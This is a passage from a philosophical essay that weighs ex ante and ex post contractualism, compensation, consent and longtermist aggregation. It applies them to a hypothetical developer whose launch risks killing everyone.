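3. Allow it if everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) focuses on the choice between the second and third policies. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. The airlines could pay each victim $500,000, which is enough to make up for the loss of an arm, or pay 50 cents to everyone at risk. Either way they can expect to pay $5 million, and before anyone is injured, either scheme has an expected value of 50 cents for each person.

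Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On this view the two schemes are equally good, and paying everyone $1 would be better than either. But no one would then owe Jeb anything beyond his dollar, which Endörfer calls callous. To the reply that most people dislike risk and would rather be insured, Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough payment in advance.

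An ex ante contractualist could also say that others still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer then asks how much help they owe him. If they owe him about $500,000 worth, contractualists who judge by what happens to the victims could permit air travel too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If they owe him only a lift to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous.

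Endörfer's objection is strongest if nobody gave Jeb a choice. It is weaker if he could have bought insurance with his payment, and Nozick points out that people paid for being at risk can pool the money to compensate those who are harmed. Much of the callousness comes from telling Jeb that a rational person would have taken the dollar when he never made that choice himself, and hypothetical consent has the same weakness.

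Endörfer prefers ex post contractualism, which judges a principle by how its possible outcomes affect the people who end up harmed or benefited. Full compensation can then make air travel acceptable, but no payment makes up for death. He would forbid a practice that was almost certain to kill someone, unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths or equally serious harms. When no one is nearly certain to suffer a harm, he lets contractualists give it less weight because it is unlikely. Oddly, this means the launch might be permissible because, with p at 2 per cent, it will probably kill nobody, but air travel that was sure to kill one farmer would not be permissible.

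Even where payment is possible, it may not justify a risk in advance. Peter Railton complained that under Nozick's proposal compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm develops this point, arguing that compensation can put a wrong right afterwards if it expresses regret and an intention not to do the same again. Nobody can sincerely express that about something she still plans to do. For example, a bully who pays for every beating is only accepting the price of continuing. Hayenhjelm gives payment a smaller role, such as compensating people who live next to a nuclear power plant once everyone has agreed that the plant is worth the risk.

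A failed launch would kill everyone, including the developer, so she would have to compensate everyone in advance. In version two, with p at 2 per cent, each of the 7.2 billion people who cannot gain loses 0.8 years of life expectancy. At $250,000 for a year of life, the American figure that Jones uses, she would owe each of them $200,000, or $1.44 quadrillion in total, which is more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. She could reduce the bill by using a lower figure for people in poor countries, but that would treat their lives as worth less. It would be better to give everyone the treatment, which would turn version two into version one.

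Nozick allows payment to replace consent only when getting consent is impossible or very expensive. A developer who could deliver $200,000 to each of 7.2 billion people could also ask for their consent.

### Consent in the three traditions

For a consequentialist, consent is mainly evidence about welfare. People generally know their own interests better than a developer does and guard them more carefully, so their agreement suggests that a risk is worth taking. But other evidence can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why a utilitarian should insist on consent when a new drug would help many people but nobody will volunteer for its risky trial. An act consequentialist can answer that forced trials would damage public trust, but this answer is weak if the trial could stay secret. A rule consequentialist has a better answer, which is that people allowed to override refusals whenever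 they feel certain will sometimes be wrong.

Many Kantians come close to making actual consent a condition of permissibility. Alan Donagan, for example, based informed consent on each person's dignity as an end. Kant himself supports this view less clearly than he seems to, because on some readings, such as Parfit's, the test is whether people could rationally agree. Requiring unanimous consent for every large project would also bring back the problem of paralysis. Steigleder avoids this problem by allowing rescues and protective social practices as alternatives to agreement.

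Contractualists replace consent with the test of reasonable rejection. People's actual choices still matter on this view, because everyone has good reason to want a say over dangers to her own life.

Suppose a well-informed world referendum rejected version one, at a 2 per cent risk, by 60 per cent to 40. A consequentialist would take the result as a sign that people value something besides years of life, but she could still favour the launch if she thought voters had misjudged the odds. Most Kantians would oppose it. Most contractualists probably would too, since anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let developers ignore such a vote. If the referendum approved the launch by the same margin, the consequentialist would have one more reason to go ahead. The Kantian would still have to justify the launch to the 40 per cent who voted against it, and the contractualist would still have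 to justify it to the children who had no vote.

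## Justifiability to each person

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint about a harm that may never happen, and whether the developer could justify her launch to a child who had no vote depends on how that is measured.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts. One candidate is "anyone may expose others to a small chance of death if some people stand to gain a great deal". A contractualist compares the strongest complaint that any one person could make against this principle with the strongest that any one person could make against each alternative, including a ban. As Endörfer explains, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else. The principle that survives is therefore normally the one that gives no individual as strong a complaint as someone would have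 under any alternative.

In an example from Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would be a reason to leave Jones where he is. A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the thought behind this by quoting C. S. Lewis's point that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody in the room is suffering 2x.

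Besides loss of well-being, Scanlon's grounds for complaint include losing control over one's own body and being unable to rely on other people's assurances. A contractualist considers the reasons that anybody in a given position would normally have, whether or not they voice them, so a small child can have a complaint against the launch.

### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, asks what contractualists should do when, unlike Jones's colleagues, they don't know who will suffer or how badly. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine, and there are three vaccines to choose from.

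| | What it does | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child, but the virus paralyses one of each child's legs | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | Keeps 999,000 children healthy, but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known | Certain death | Death |

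Everyone in the debate prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, since losing the use of a leg is much less bad than dying. They disagree about vaccine 2, which will kill about 1,000 children if all of them receive it and is virtually certain to kill at least one. An ex post contractualist, who judges by outcomes, counts that child's complaint about dying in full, without discounting it for the low odds each child faced, and so chooses vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist judges by each child's prospects. She chooses vaccine 2, because a chance of death of at most one in a thousand grounds a weaker complaint than the certain loss of the use of a leg.

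Frick's main argument for judging by prospects starts with a single child. In Rüger's version, her life is worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she dies. Vaccine 1 then has an expected value of 8 for her, and vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about this child would give her vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Afterwards the doctor could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that he had done what was best for their child given what he knew at the time, which he could not say if he had used vaccine 1.

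Frick also thinks that ex post contractualists overlook the difference between vaccines 2 and 3. With vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, but with vaccine 3 there are particular children who we know will die, and we cannot justify our choice to them.

The argument seems to prove too much, because it could also justify choosing a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone's prospects might improve, since each person would probably benefit from the experiments and probably not be chosen. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for this reason, though he later changed his mind and credited Frick. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) reports Frick's reply that every stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time. When the experiments begin, the doctors know who the subjects are, and those subjects no longer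 have prospects that count in the policy's favour. This reply is good, but it doesn't protect people against the launch, which happens in a single step.

### Names, boxes and headaches

Rüger's objection concerns a fourth vaccine that is also certain to fail for exactly 1,000 children with a particular gene. The doctors tested everyone and found those children, but then a computer failure destroyed the records. As far as anyone can now tell, each child has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so Frick must treat this vaccine like vaccine 2 and permit it. If a technician recovered the records, Frick would have to forbid the vaccine, even though nothing about it or the children would have changed.

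Rüger illustrates the point with a villain who has shut 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavier glass, which will stop the bullets but crack, leaving the occupants slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. You must tell the villain whether to shoot at the one box or at the 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, so you can't tell who is in which, shooting at the 25 gives each hostage an expected score of 9.52, while shooting at the ordinary box gives each of them 9.62. An ex ante contractualist must therefore tell the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill whoever is inside.

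The number of hostages decides the case. The same calculation supports saving the person in the ordinary box when 19 people are in heavy boxes, and letting the villain shoot when 21 are. Yet no disfigured hostage suffers more because others are disfigured too. Contractualists refuse to add up small harms because they want to avoid this kind of result. Frick describes the calculation as counting the numbers without aggregating, but that distinction makes little difference to the person in the ordinary box.

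Small chances of death cause similar trouble for people who allow limited adding up of harms across people. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, starts from two common beliefs, that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death and that no number of migraines can. Suppose that ten million people have migraines, and each would sensibly accept a one-in-ten-million chance of death to be rid of hers, much as people accept the risk of driving to a pharmacy. Giving them all a cure that was certain to kill exactly one of them, at random, would then improve everyone's prospects. An ex ante contractualist would permit this, although she would refuse to kill a named person to cure ten million migraines.

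Frick concedes that judging by prospects can go too far. Suppose the money needed to rescue one trapped miner could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of his colleagues. The miner has a stronger complaint against certain death than any colleague has against an extra two percentage points of risk, so the ex ante view favours the rescue. With 100 colleagues, the rescue leads to two more expected deaths, which Frick accepts, but with a million it leads to 20,000. At some point, he says, contractualism must give way to a more general concern for people's well-being.

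Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could make the same appeal whenever their own theory gave unwelcome results, and that a theory that allows this explains little. The appeal doesn't help with the glass boxes either, because 25 small disfigurements add up to 12.5 points and a death to only 10. He prefers an ex post view that accounts for the likelihood of harm, and notes that Horton and Michael Otsuka have proposed similar views. In the mine with 100 colleagues, for example, the chance that the rescue will lead to two or more deaths is only about 60 per cent, so two deaths should not count as if they were certain.

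### Four ways to endanger California

Otsuka devised a series of cases to find out what contractualists disagree about, and Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, added a final one. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching, and the government has several ways to stop it. One will certainly cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg. The others endanger the 40 million people of California instead.

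| Case | Danger to Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain gene, whom nobody can identify | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks one person at random and kills them | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each person and has a one-in-40-million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning poisonous and killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

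As far as anyone knows, each Californian faces the same one-in-40-million risk in all four cases. An ex ante contractualist of Frick's kind would therefore always save Bob's leg. Otsuka thinks that in Dust and Wheel the government should let Bob lose his leg, because otherwise a real person will die, and it should not matter that we don't know who.

Guns is harder for an ex post contractualist, since perhaps nobody will die. If she counted complaints about death only when a death is certain, the government could make the wheel acceptable by giving it a tiny chance of jamming. Steuwer suggests a better rule, on which the contractualist ranks the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off and discounts each position's complaint by the chance that the person in it escapes harm. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63 per cent chance of death, the second worst-off 26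 per cent, the third 8 per cent, and so on.

Under this rule, Gas becomes a serious problem. The gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning poisonous, in which case it kills everyone in California, so even the worst-off Californian's complaint is trivial next to the loss of a leg. The ex post contractualist must therefore release the gas to save Bob's leg, even though she would not spin the wheel to save it and both acts have the same expected death toll. She could avoid this by adding up the 40 million tiny complaints, but then she would have to explain why nobody may add up the football viewers' annoyance.

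Steuwer has another objection to the ex post view. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless someone adds a chemical to the water, and the chemical gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of death. The chance of at least one death is 63 per cent for the whole state, but just over 1 per cent for Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. If death discounted to 1 per cent is a weaker complaint than losing a finger, the ex post view allows each county of that size to use the chemical but forbids the state to do the same for all of them, even though it is hard to say which resident the state would be wronging.

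His own solution is to judge by prospects, but to base them on objective chances instead of what people know. In Dust, the cloud is certain to kill the person with the gene, so she has a full complaint. In Wheel, no particular person is certain to die beforehand, and whoever dies is merely unlucky. He supports the distinction with a story about an air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived. If half the pilots had flown one-way missions with heavier bombs, the other half could have stayed safe, but those at the base refused to condemn men to certain death. The story is suggestive, though the man who told it couldn't vouch for its truth.

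Steuwer's view deals well with Rüger's case of the lost records, since the 1,000 children are doomed whether or not anyone can name them. It also implies that a rare fatal reaction to a vaccine counts for much more if it comes from an unknown gene than if it comes from a random mutation, even if the death rates are equal. Steuwer accepts this odd consequence.

The view is even harder to apply to a new technology. How the developer has built her system may already determine whether it will kill everyone, just as it was already settled before the 1945 test in New Mexico whether the air could burn. If so, everybody is already doomed or already safe, and the 2 per cent reflects only her ignorance. In Dust, we at least know that somebody has the gene. Steuwer would need a further rule for cases in which we don't know whether anyone is doomed.

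### Whether planes could still fly

An ex post contractualist normally forbids air travel that is sure to kill a farmer on the ground. Critics object that almost any large and useful activity will eventually kill someone, so the same reasoning would rule out most bridge building and fast driving.

Endörfer answers that, even where compensation is impossible, the ex post view forbids less than its critics think. A tiny risk to a few people doesn't make any harm foreseeable. He suggests that a harm becomes foreseeable roughly when each of n people faces a risk of 1/n. Even where deaths are foreseeable, avoiding the risk may also cause deaths. If speeding ambulances will run over one person, and slow ones will leave two patients to die, the strongest complaints on each side are equal and the larger number can break the tie. Suikkanen reports that Sune Holm, another defender of the ex post view,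 makes a similar point about flying, which also saves lives and prevents serious burdens. This is true of air ambulances and deliveries of medicine, but does little to justify holiday flights.

Rahul Kumar defends aviation on ex ante grounds. In his view, people have good reason to want the opportunities that flying gives them, and a principle permitting it can address the worries of people on the ground if it requires proper care from airlines and compensation for anyone who is hurt. Kumar also holds that people can reject some conduct, such as discrimination, for what it is rather than for what it causes. An ex ante contractualist can therefore condemn a reckless developer even when the developer offers people good prospects.

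Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by judging how people end up, but allowing each person to complain about the risks she lived under as well as the harm she suffered. A child killed by vaccine 2 can complain of her death and of having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of it. A child given vaccine 1 can complain of her paralysed leg and of having been certain to suffer it. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger total complaint, and vaccine 2 is the right choice after all.

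This appears to count the paralysis twice, once as a harm and once as a risk of that harm. The weight given to risk is also adjustable. Suikkanen points out that for any verdict a critic finds plausible, some version of his view yields it. He regards this as an advantage because it protects the view from counterexamples. But someone who doesn't already know whether a launch is permissible would have to decide that before she could choose the weight.

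### The launch, one complaint at a time

Suppose that in version two of the launch case everyone now has exactly 40 years left. At a 2 per cent risk, each person who cannot gain from the launch loses 0.8 expected years if it goes ahead, and each person who can gain forgoes 18.8 expected years if it does not. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, measures the strength of an ex ante complaint by the difference an act makes to a person's expected well-being. The largest complaint against holding back is more than 23 times as strong as the largest complaint against launching. An ex ante contractualist who measures complaints only in years should therefore approve the launch.

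In general, she should approve it if 60 × (1 − p) − 40 > 40 × p, which holds when p is below 20 per cent. The consequentialist cut-off for version two was 4.8 per cent, so contractualism permits a much higher risk here than consequentialism does, despite its reputation for protecting individuals from other people's gambles. The table shows what happens when fewer people stand to gain.

| Who gains 20 years | Expected-value rule: launch if p is below | Largest ex ante complaint: launch if p is below |
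|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33% | 33% |
| One person in ten | 4.8% | 20% |
| One person in a thousand | 0.05% | 20% |
| One person in the world | About one in 16 billion | 20% |

In the bottom row, the developer could expose 8 billion people to a nearly 20 per cent chance of death so that one of them might live for 60 years instead of 40. If success gave that person 1,400 years, the cut-off would rise to 94 per cent. The rule against adding up complaints protects Jones from the football viewers, but here it prevents billions of people from combining their objections to a danger they all share.

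Comparing complaints in this way also favours launching sooner. Suppose one of the people who could gain has a month to live. She would gain almost 59 years from a launch today and nothing from a launch next year. If a year of research would halve the 2 per cent risk, waiting would be worth at most about 0.6 years to anybody else. Even if today's risk were 40 per cent and the research would remove it, she would lose about 36 years by waiting, while nobody else would gain more than 24. A consequentialist following Bostrom's timing rule would usually wait for such rapid progress.

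Frick could appeal to general well-being here, as he does in the mine case. That would rule out the cases in which only a few people gain, but not the original version two, because at a 2 per cent risk the total gain in years of life is still much larger than the total loss.

The calculation may leave out how much people dislike gambling with their lives. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that ex ante contractualists propose, because attitudes to risk differ. But if everyone were so cautious that they would accept at most a 13 per cent chance of death to double their remaining years, the complaint against holding back would still be about three times as strong as the complaint against launching, down from 23 times.

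A more promising reply is that prospects are the wrong measure when people's interests conflict. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that one model of risk need not suit every case, and reserves the ex ante model for cases in which everyone's claims align when the agent acts. Version one would come close to this if everyone had 40 years left, but in a real population the young would lose and the old would gain. In version two, nine people in ten have nothing to gain, so their claims conflict with everyone else's from the start.

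### Being endangered and being denied a benefit

The sum above gives equal weight to a year lost because of the launch and a year missed because there was no launch. Many contractualists would give more weight to the complaint of someone whom the developer puts in danger. To reverse the verdict at a 2 per cent risk, that complaint would have to count at least 23.5 times as much as the complaint of someone who misses out. If it counts ten times as much, the cut-off in version two falls from 20 to 4.3 per cent.

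Steuwer's defence of the ex ante view contains a good reason for some extra weight. He argues that the person killed by the roulette wheel can't complain about the government's choice. If she alone had faced a one-in-40-million danger, she would not have been allowed to avoid it if that meant Bob losing his leg, and the government, which owes her no special favour, made the same choice. This argument works because the risk is minute. Hardly anyone thinks that a person must accept a one-in-50 chance of death to give a stranger 20 more years of life. If she may refuse that risk, she has a strong complaint against a developer who imposes it on her without asking.

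Extra weight of this size is enough to forbid version two, but it would not forbid ordinary activities that put others at slight risk. Suppose an ambulance speeding to save a patient's leg exposes a passer-by with 40 years left to live to a one-in-four-million chance of death. Her expected loss is about five minutes of life. Multiplying it by 25 makes it a little over two hours, which is still far less serious than losing a leg.

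But the people who would miss out may also have more at stake than the word "benefit" suggests. A woman with a fatal disease, for example, could lose 60 years of life. In her case, the argument from what a bystander must accept matters more than the multiplier. She has a strong claim to help from people who can give it safely, but a much weaker claim that 7.2 billion others should risk their lives for her. Contractualists can reasonably disagree about how much weaker it is, and Scanlon's test doesn't specify this.

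### Dying together or separately

Now suppose that each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of dying from the system, instead of everybody dying at once if it fails, and that survivors get the same benefits as before. The expected death toll is still 160 million. Each person's prospects are also unchanged, so an ex ante contractualist judges both launches the same way.

An ex post contractualist who follows Steuwer's discounting rule reaches different verdicts in the two cases. With independent risks, it is practically certain that somebody will die, and the death toll will almost certainly be within 100,000 of 160 million. The worst-off person's complaint about losing 40 years is therefore not discounted. It outweighs anybody's complaint about missing out on 20 years, so the developer may not launch. In the original case, there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 2 per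 cent chance of extinction. The worst-off person's complaint is therefore discounted to 2 per cent of 40 years, or 0.8 years, and the launch is permissible.

The result is even more extreme in the town of 100,000 people. After discounting, the complaint about a faint pollutant counts for 63 per cent of a death, and the complaint about a single explosion counts for one 100,000th of a death.

Fairness gives some reason to treat the cases differently. When deaths are independent, some people die so that their neighbours can live longer, whereas nobody benefits from anybody else's death when everyone shares the same fate. But this difference is not enough to justify rejecting the first kind of risk and accepting the second. A developer whose system posed independent risks could make it acceptable to an ex post contractualist by redesigning it so that if it killed anyone, it killed everyone. Nobody's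 chances would improve, and the worst outcome would go from 160 million deaths to 8 billion, so a rule that favours this change needs correcting.

Contractualists who refuse to add up complaints would also do little to prevent shared disasters. In an example of Curran's, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would reduce a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from ten in ten million to five in ten million. With 100 million inhabitants, the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it reduces each inhabitant's risk by only one in two million, while each patient is otherwise certain to die, so an ex ante contractualist saves the patients. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, an ex post contractualist must do the same, because the research also reduces the chance that anyone dies in it by only one in two million.

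Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular versions of both views for reasons of this kind, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people. Steuwer suggests that a large enough number of expected victims could override individual complaints, much as moderate deontologists let a large enough good override the duty not to kill. Either amendment could rule out endangering the whole world for one person's sake, but neither clearly forbids version two at a 2 per cent risk, because very many people would also gain.

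An ex post contractualist could reach a stricter verdict by applying Scanlon's idea that principles cover many acts. A principle that allowed launches at a 2 per cent risk of failure would apply to every developer with such a system. After about 230 independent launches, the chance of at least one failure would be 99 per cent, and she could then discount the complaint about death only slightly. As in the Santa Barbara case, the series looks unacceptable even though one launch looks acceptable. Here, though, judging the series seems right, because anyone who accepts the principle must expect others to rely on it.

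For version two at a 2 per cent risk, the verdicts are as follows.

| Version of contractualism | Everyone dies together or nobody does | Independent risk to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, counting all years alike | Permits | Permits |
| Ex ante, with danger counting 25 times as much as a missed benefit | Forbids | Forbids |
| Ex post, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | Permits | Forbids |
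| Ex post, judging a principle that covers hundreds of launches | Probably forbids | Forbids |

Contractualism therefore has both permissive and prohibitive versions, and the permissive ones can permit risks that consequentialism forbids. A developer who said she could justify her launch to each person would have to explain which complaints she counted and how much weight she gave to the danger she was creating.

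## People who do not yet exist

Every verdict on the launch so far has been based only on people now alive, so the worst possible outcome was 8 billion deaths. But extinction would also prevent anyone from being born later. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who will exist only if we choose one way matter too, so their loss makes extinction worse, perhaps by far more than the deaths do. On the person-affecting view, the absence of those lives does not make extinction worse.

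### How the future changes the sum

Suppose 10^16 people, or ten million billion, will live if humanity survives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Bostrom offered 10^16 as a conservative figure because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Thorstad quotes the passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series in which he argues that such estimates are inflated.

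The table gives the highest risk at which launching has a higher expected value than not launching, assuming that each future person lives 80 years and that a successful launch benefits only people now alive.

| Future people if humanity survives | Version one, 60 years | Version two, 60 years | Version one, 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 33% | 4.8% | 97% |
| 100 billion | 1.9% | 0.2% | 57% |
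| 100 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 10^16 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 74,000 |

Curran (2022) notes in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill regard 100 trillion as a very conservative estimate of the number of future people. The figure of 100 billion comes from assuming a constant 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year from other causes. Humanity could then expect to last another 1,000 years, with perhaps 100 million births in each. Anyone who relies on the larger figures must therefore believe that these other dangers will eventually become very small.

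The assumption about who benefits matters just as much. If nobody would find the treatment without this launch, and it would lengthen every future life by half, the cut-off in version one would go back up to about one third. But a developer who waits can usually still provide the treatment later, so people born centuries from now would lose very little by the delay.

### Why safety outweighs speed

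*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, counting everyone who could ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Utilitarians therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to settle space as quickly as possible.

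Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should reduce existential risk first and care about speed only when it makes no difference to safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. If the future will last a billion years, a delay of one year loses a billionth of it, but an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth, as much as a delay of 10 million years. By this reasoning, it would be worth waiting 20 million years to remove the 2 per cent risk from the launch.

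The conclusion does not hold on a person-affecting view. Bostrom points out that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. His later paper, which compares superintelligence to surgery, works out that balance in detail. The two papers give very different advice but are consistent, because the earlier one includes people who might exist in the future and the later one considers only those who exist now.

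### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Bostrom's argument for patience assumes that waiting is not itself dangerous. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on humanity's level of technology. If people pass through the dangerous levels twice as fast, they are exposed to each danger for half as long, and the total risk falls. If they stop permanently at a level with any risk, catastrophe is certain eventually.

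A second reason for speed is that people will give up more for safety as they get richer, as in Jones's model. The yearly risk may then rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In one illustration, the risk is 0.1 per cent this year and grows by 2 per cent a year for the next few decades, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of risk.

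These numbers do not help the developer's case much. Her launch adds a 2 per cent risk, so it would have to advance humanity by about 17 years to break even. If a year of research would halve that risk, waiting for it would expose people to about 0.1 percentage points of risk from other sources but cut the risk from her launch by 1 percentage point.

The model also fits her case badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of introducing it. If each invention carries a one-time risk when it is introduced, inventing things faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and only stopping reduces it. Their main result also requires all technologies to advance together and governments to respond sensibly, and they give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous ones makes catastrophe certain. They argue well against halting progress in general,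 but their argument supports hurrying a single dangerous system only if that system would protect people from the other dangers.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If 10^16 lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. A consequentialist who maximises expected value would let a million people die to avoid it. Philosophers call the general attitude fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an extremely good one is even better.

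Beckstead and Thomas (2024) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that avoiding fanaticism has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose you are certain to save 1,000 people. Someone offers to multiply that number by ten if you let your chance of success fall from 100 per cent to 99. The offer is then repeated, each time multiplying the number by ten and reducing your chance by a hundredth of its current value. Each trade looks well worth making, but after about 1,375 of them you have only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anybody.

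Beckstead and Thomas call you reckless if you prefer that final gamble to the certainty you started with. They call you timid if you refuse one of the trades, because you pass up an enormous gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to accept that each gamble in the chain is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

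*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes avoiding fanaticism by discounting probabilities below some threshold. This brings back the problem that risks below a threshold can add up. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also undermining the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors.

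This dispute does not help the developer, because a probability of 2 per cent is not tiny. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a million can still regard a one-in-50 chance of losing the whole future as a decisive reason not to launch. The dispute would matter for a far safer system, with a risk near the cut-off of one in 5 million.

### Whether anyone could complain about extinction

Contractualists cannot simply add the lost future to their side of the argument. Someone can reject a principle only because of what it does to her, and people who never exist seem to have nothing done to them. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

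- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can object to human extinction only because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it would cause existing people. On her account, the launch could be wrong because it might kill 8 billion people who had not agreed to it, but the end of humanity would not make it more wrong. There is also no obvious contractualist objection to an extinction that everyone chooses, for example by having no more children.

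Suppose a failed launch left some survivors, whose descendants lived in poverty for thousands of years. Scanlon holds that we owe a justification to people who will actually exist, so a contractualist could object on the descendants' behalf. Oddly, if the failure left no descendants, there would be no future people on whose behalf she could object. Even the objection about poverty faces the non-identity problem. Without the launch, people would have met and had children at different times, so these particular descendants would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly say that the launch made them worse off.

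Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject the assumption that nobody can be harmed by never existing. But Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which compares work to prevent extinction with the charity Against Malaria Foundation, argues that possible people might still have only very weak claims. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so one couple has about 700 quadrillion possible combinations. Any particular possible person will almost certainly never exist, whatever we do, and her expected loss from extinction is therefore tiny. The argument works only if contractualists consider possible people one by one. A claim that belonged to "whoever is born in 2200" would not be weakened by these odds, though after extinction nobody would exist to hold it.

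### Weak claims even for people who will exist

Curran sets these problems aside by assuming that future people can complain just as living people can, but she argues that their claims on anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe would still be very weak. On both the ex ante and the ex post view, her philanthropist had to favour ten dying patients over research expected to save 50 lives, because the research would lower the risk to each of 100 million people by only one in two million. She argues that most attempts to help the distant future are similar, because we have so little control over it that we can improve any one person's prospects only slightly.

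Some contractualists let weaker complaints add up against a stronger one, provided they are not too much weaker. Curran tests whether a complaint is strong enough to count by asking whether someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A tiny risk of death is therefore too weak to count against a nearly certain death, even when 100 million such risks are combined.

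In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers whether this discredits contractualism instead. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the government can either remove the danger or pay to treat one dying man, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same reasoning favours treating Donald, a conclusion Curran admits is hard to accept.

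Her main reply is that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention at once. Some flood or eruption will almost certainly happen, so the programme will almost certainly save somebody. A programme against distant catastrophes would need an impractical number of projects to be almost certain of saving anybody. She recognises that this reply does not clearly justify a programme with only a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and that it allows useless projects to be justified as part of a useful programme. At the end of her earlier paper, she suspects that no moral theory can both stop small harms from outweighing a death and let us attend to catastrophic risks.

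### From failing to help to creating the danger

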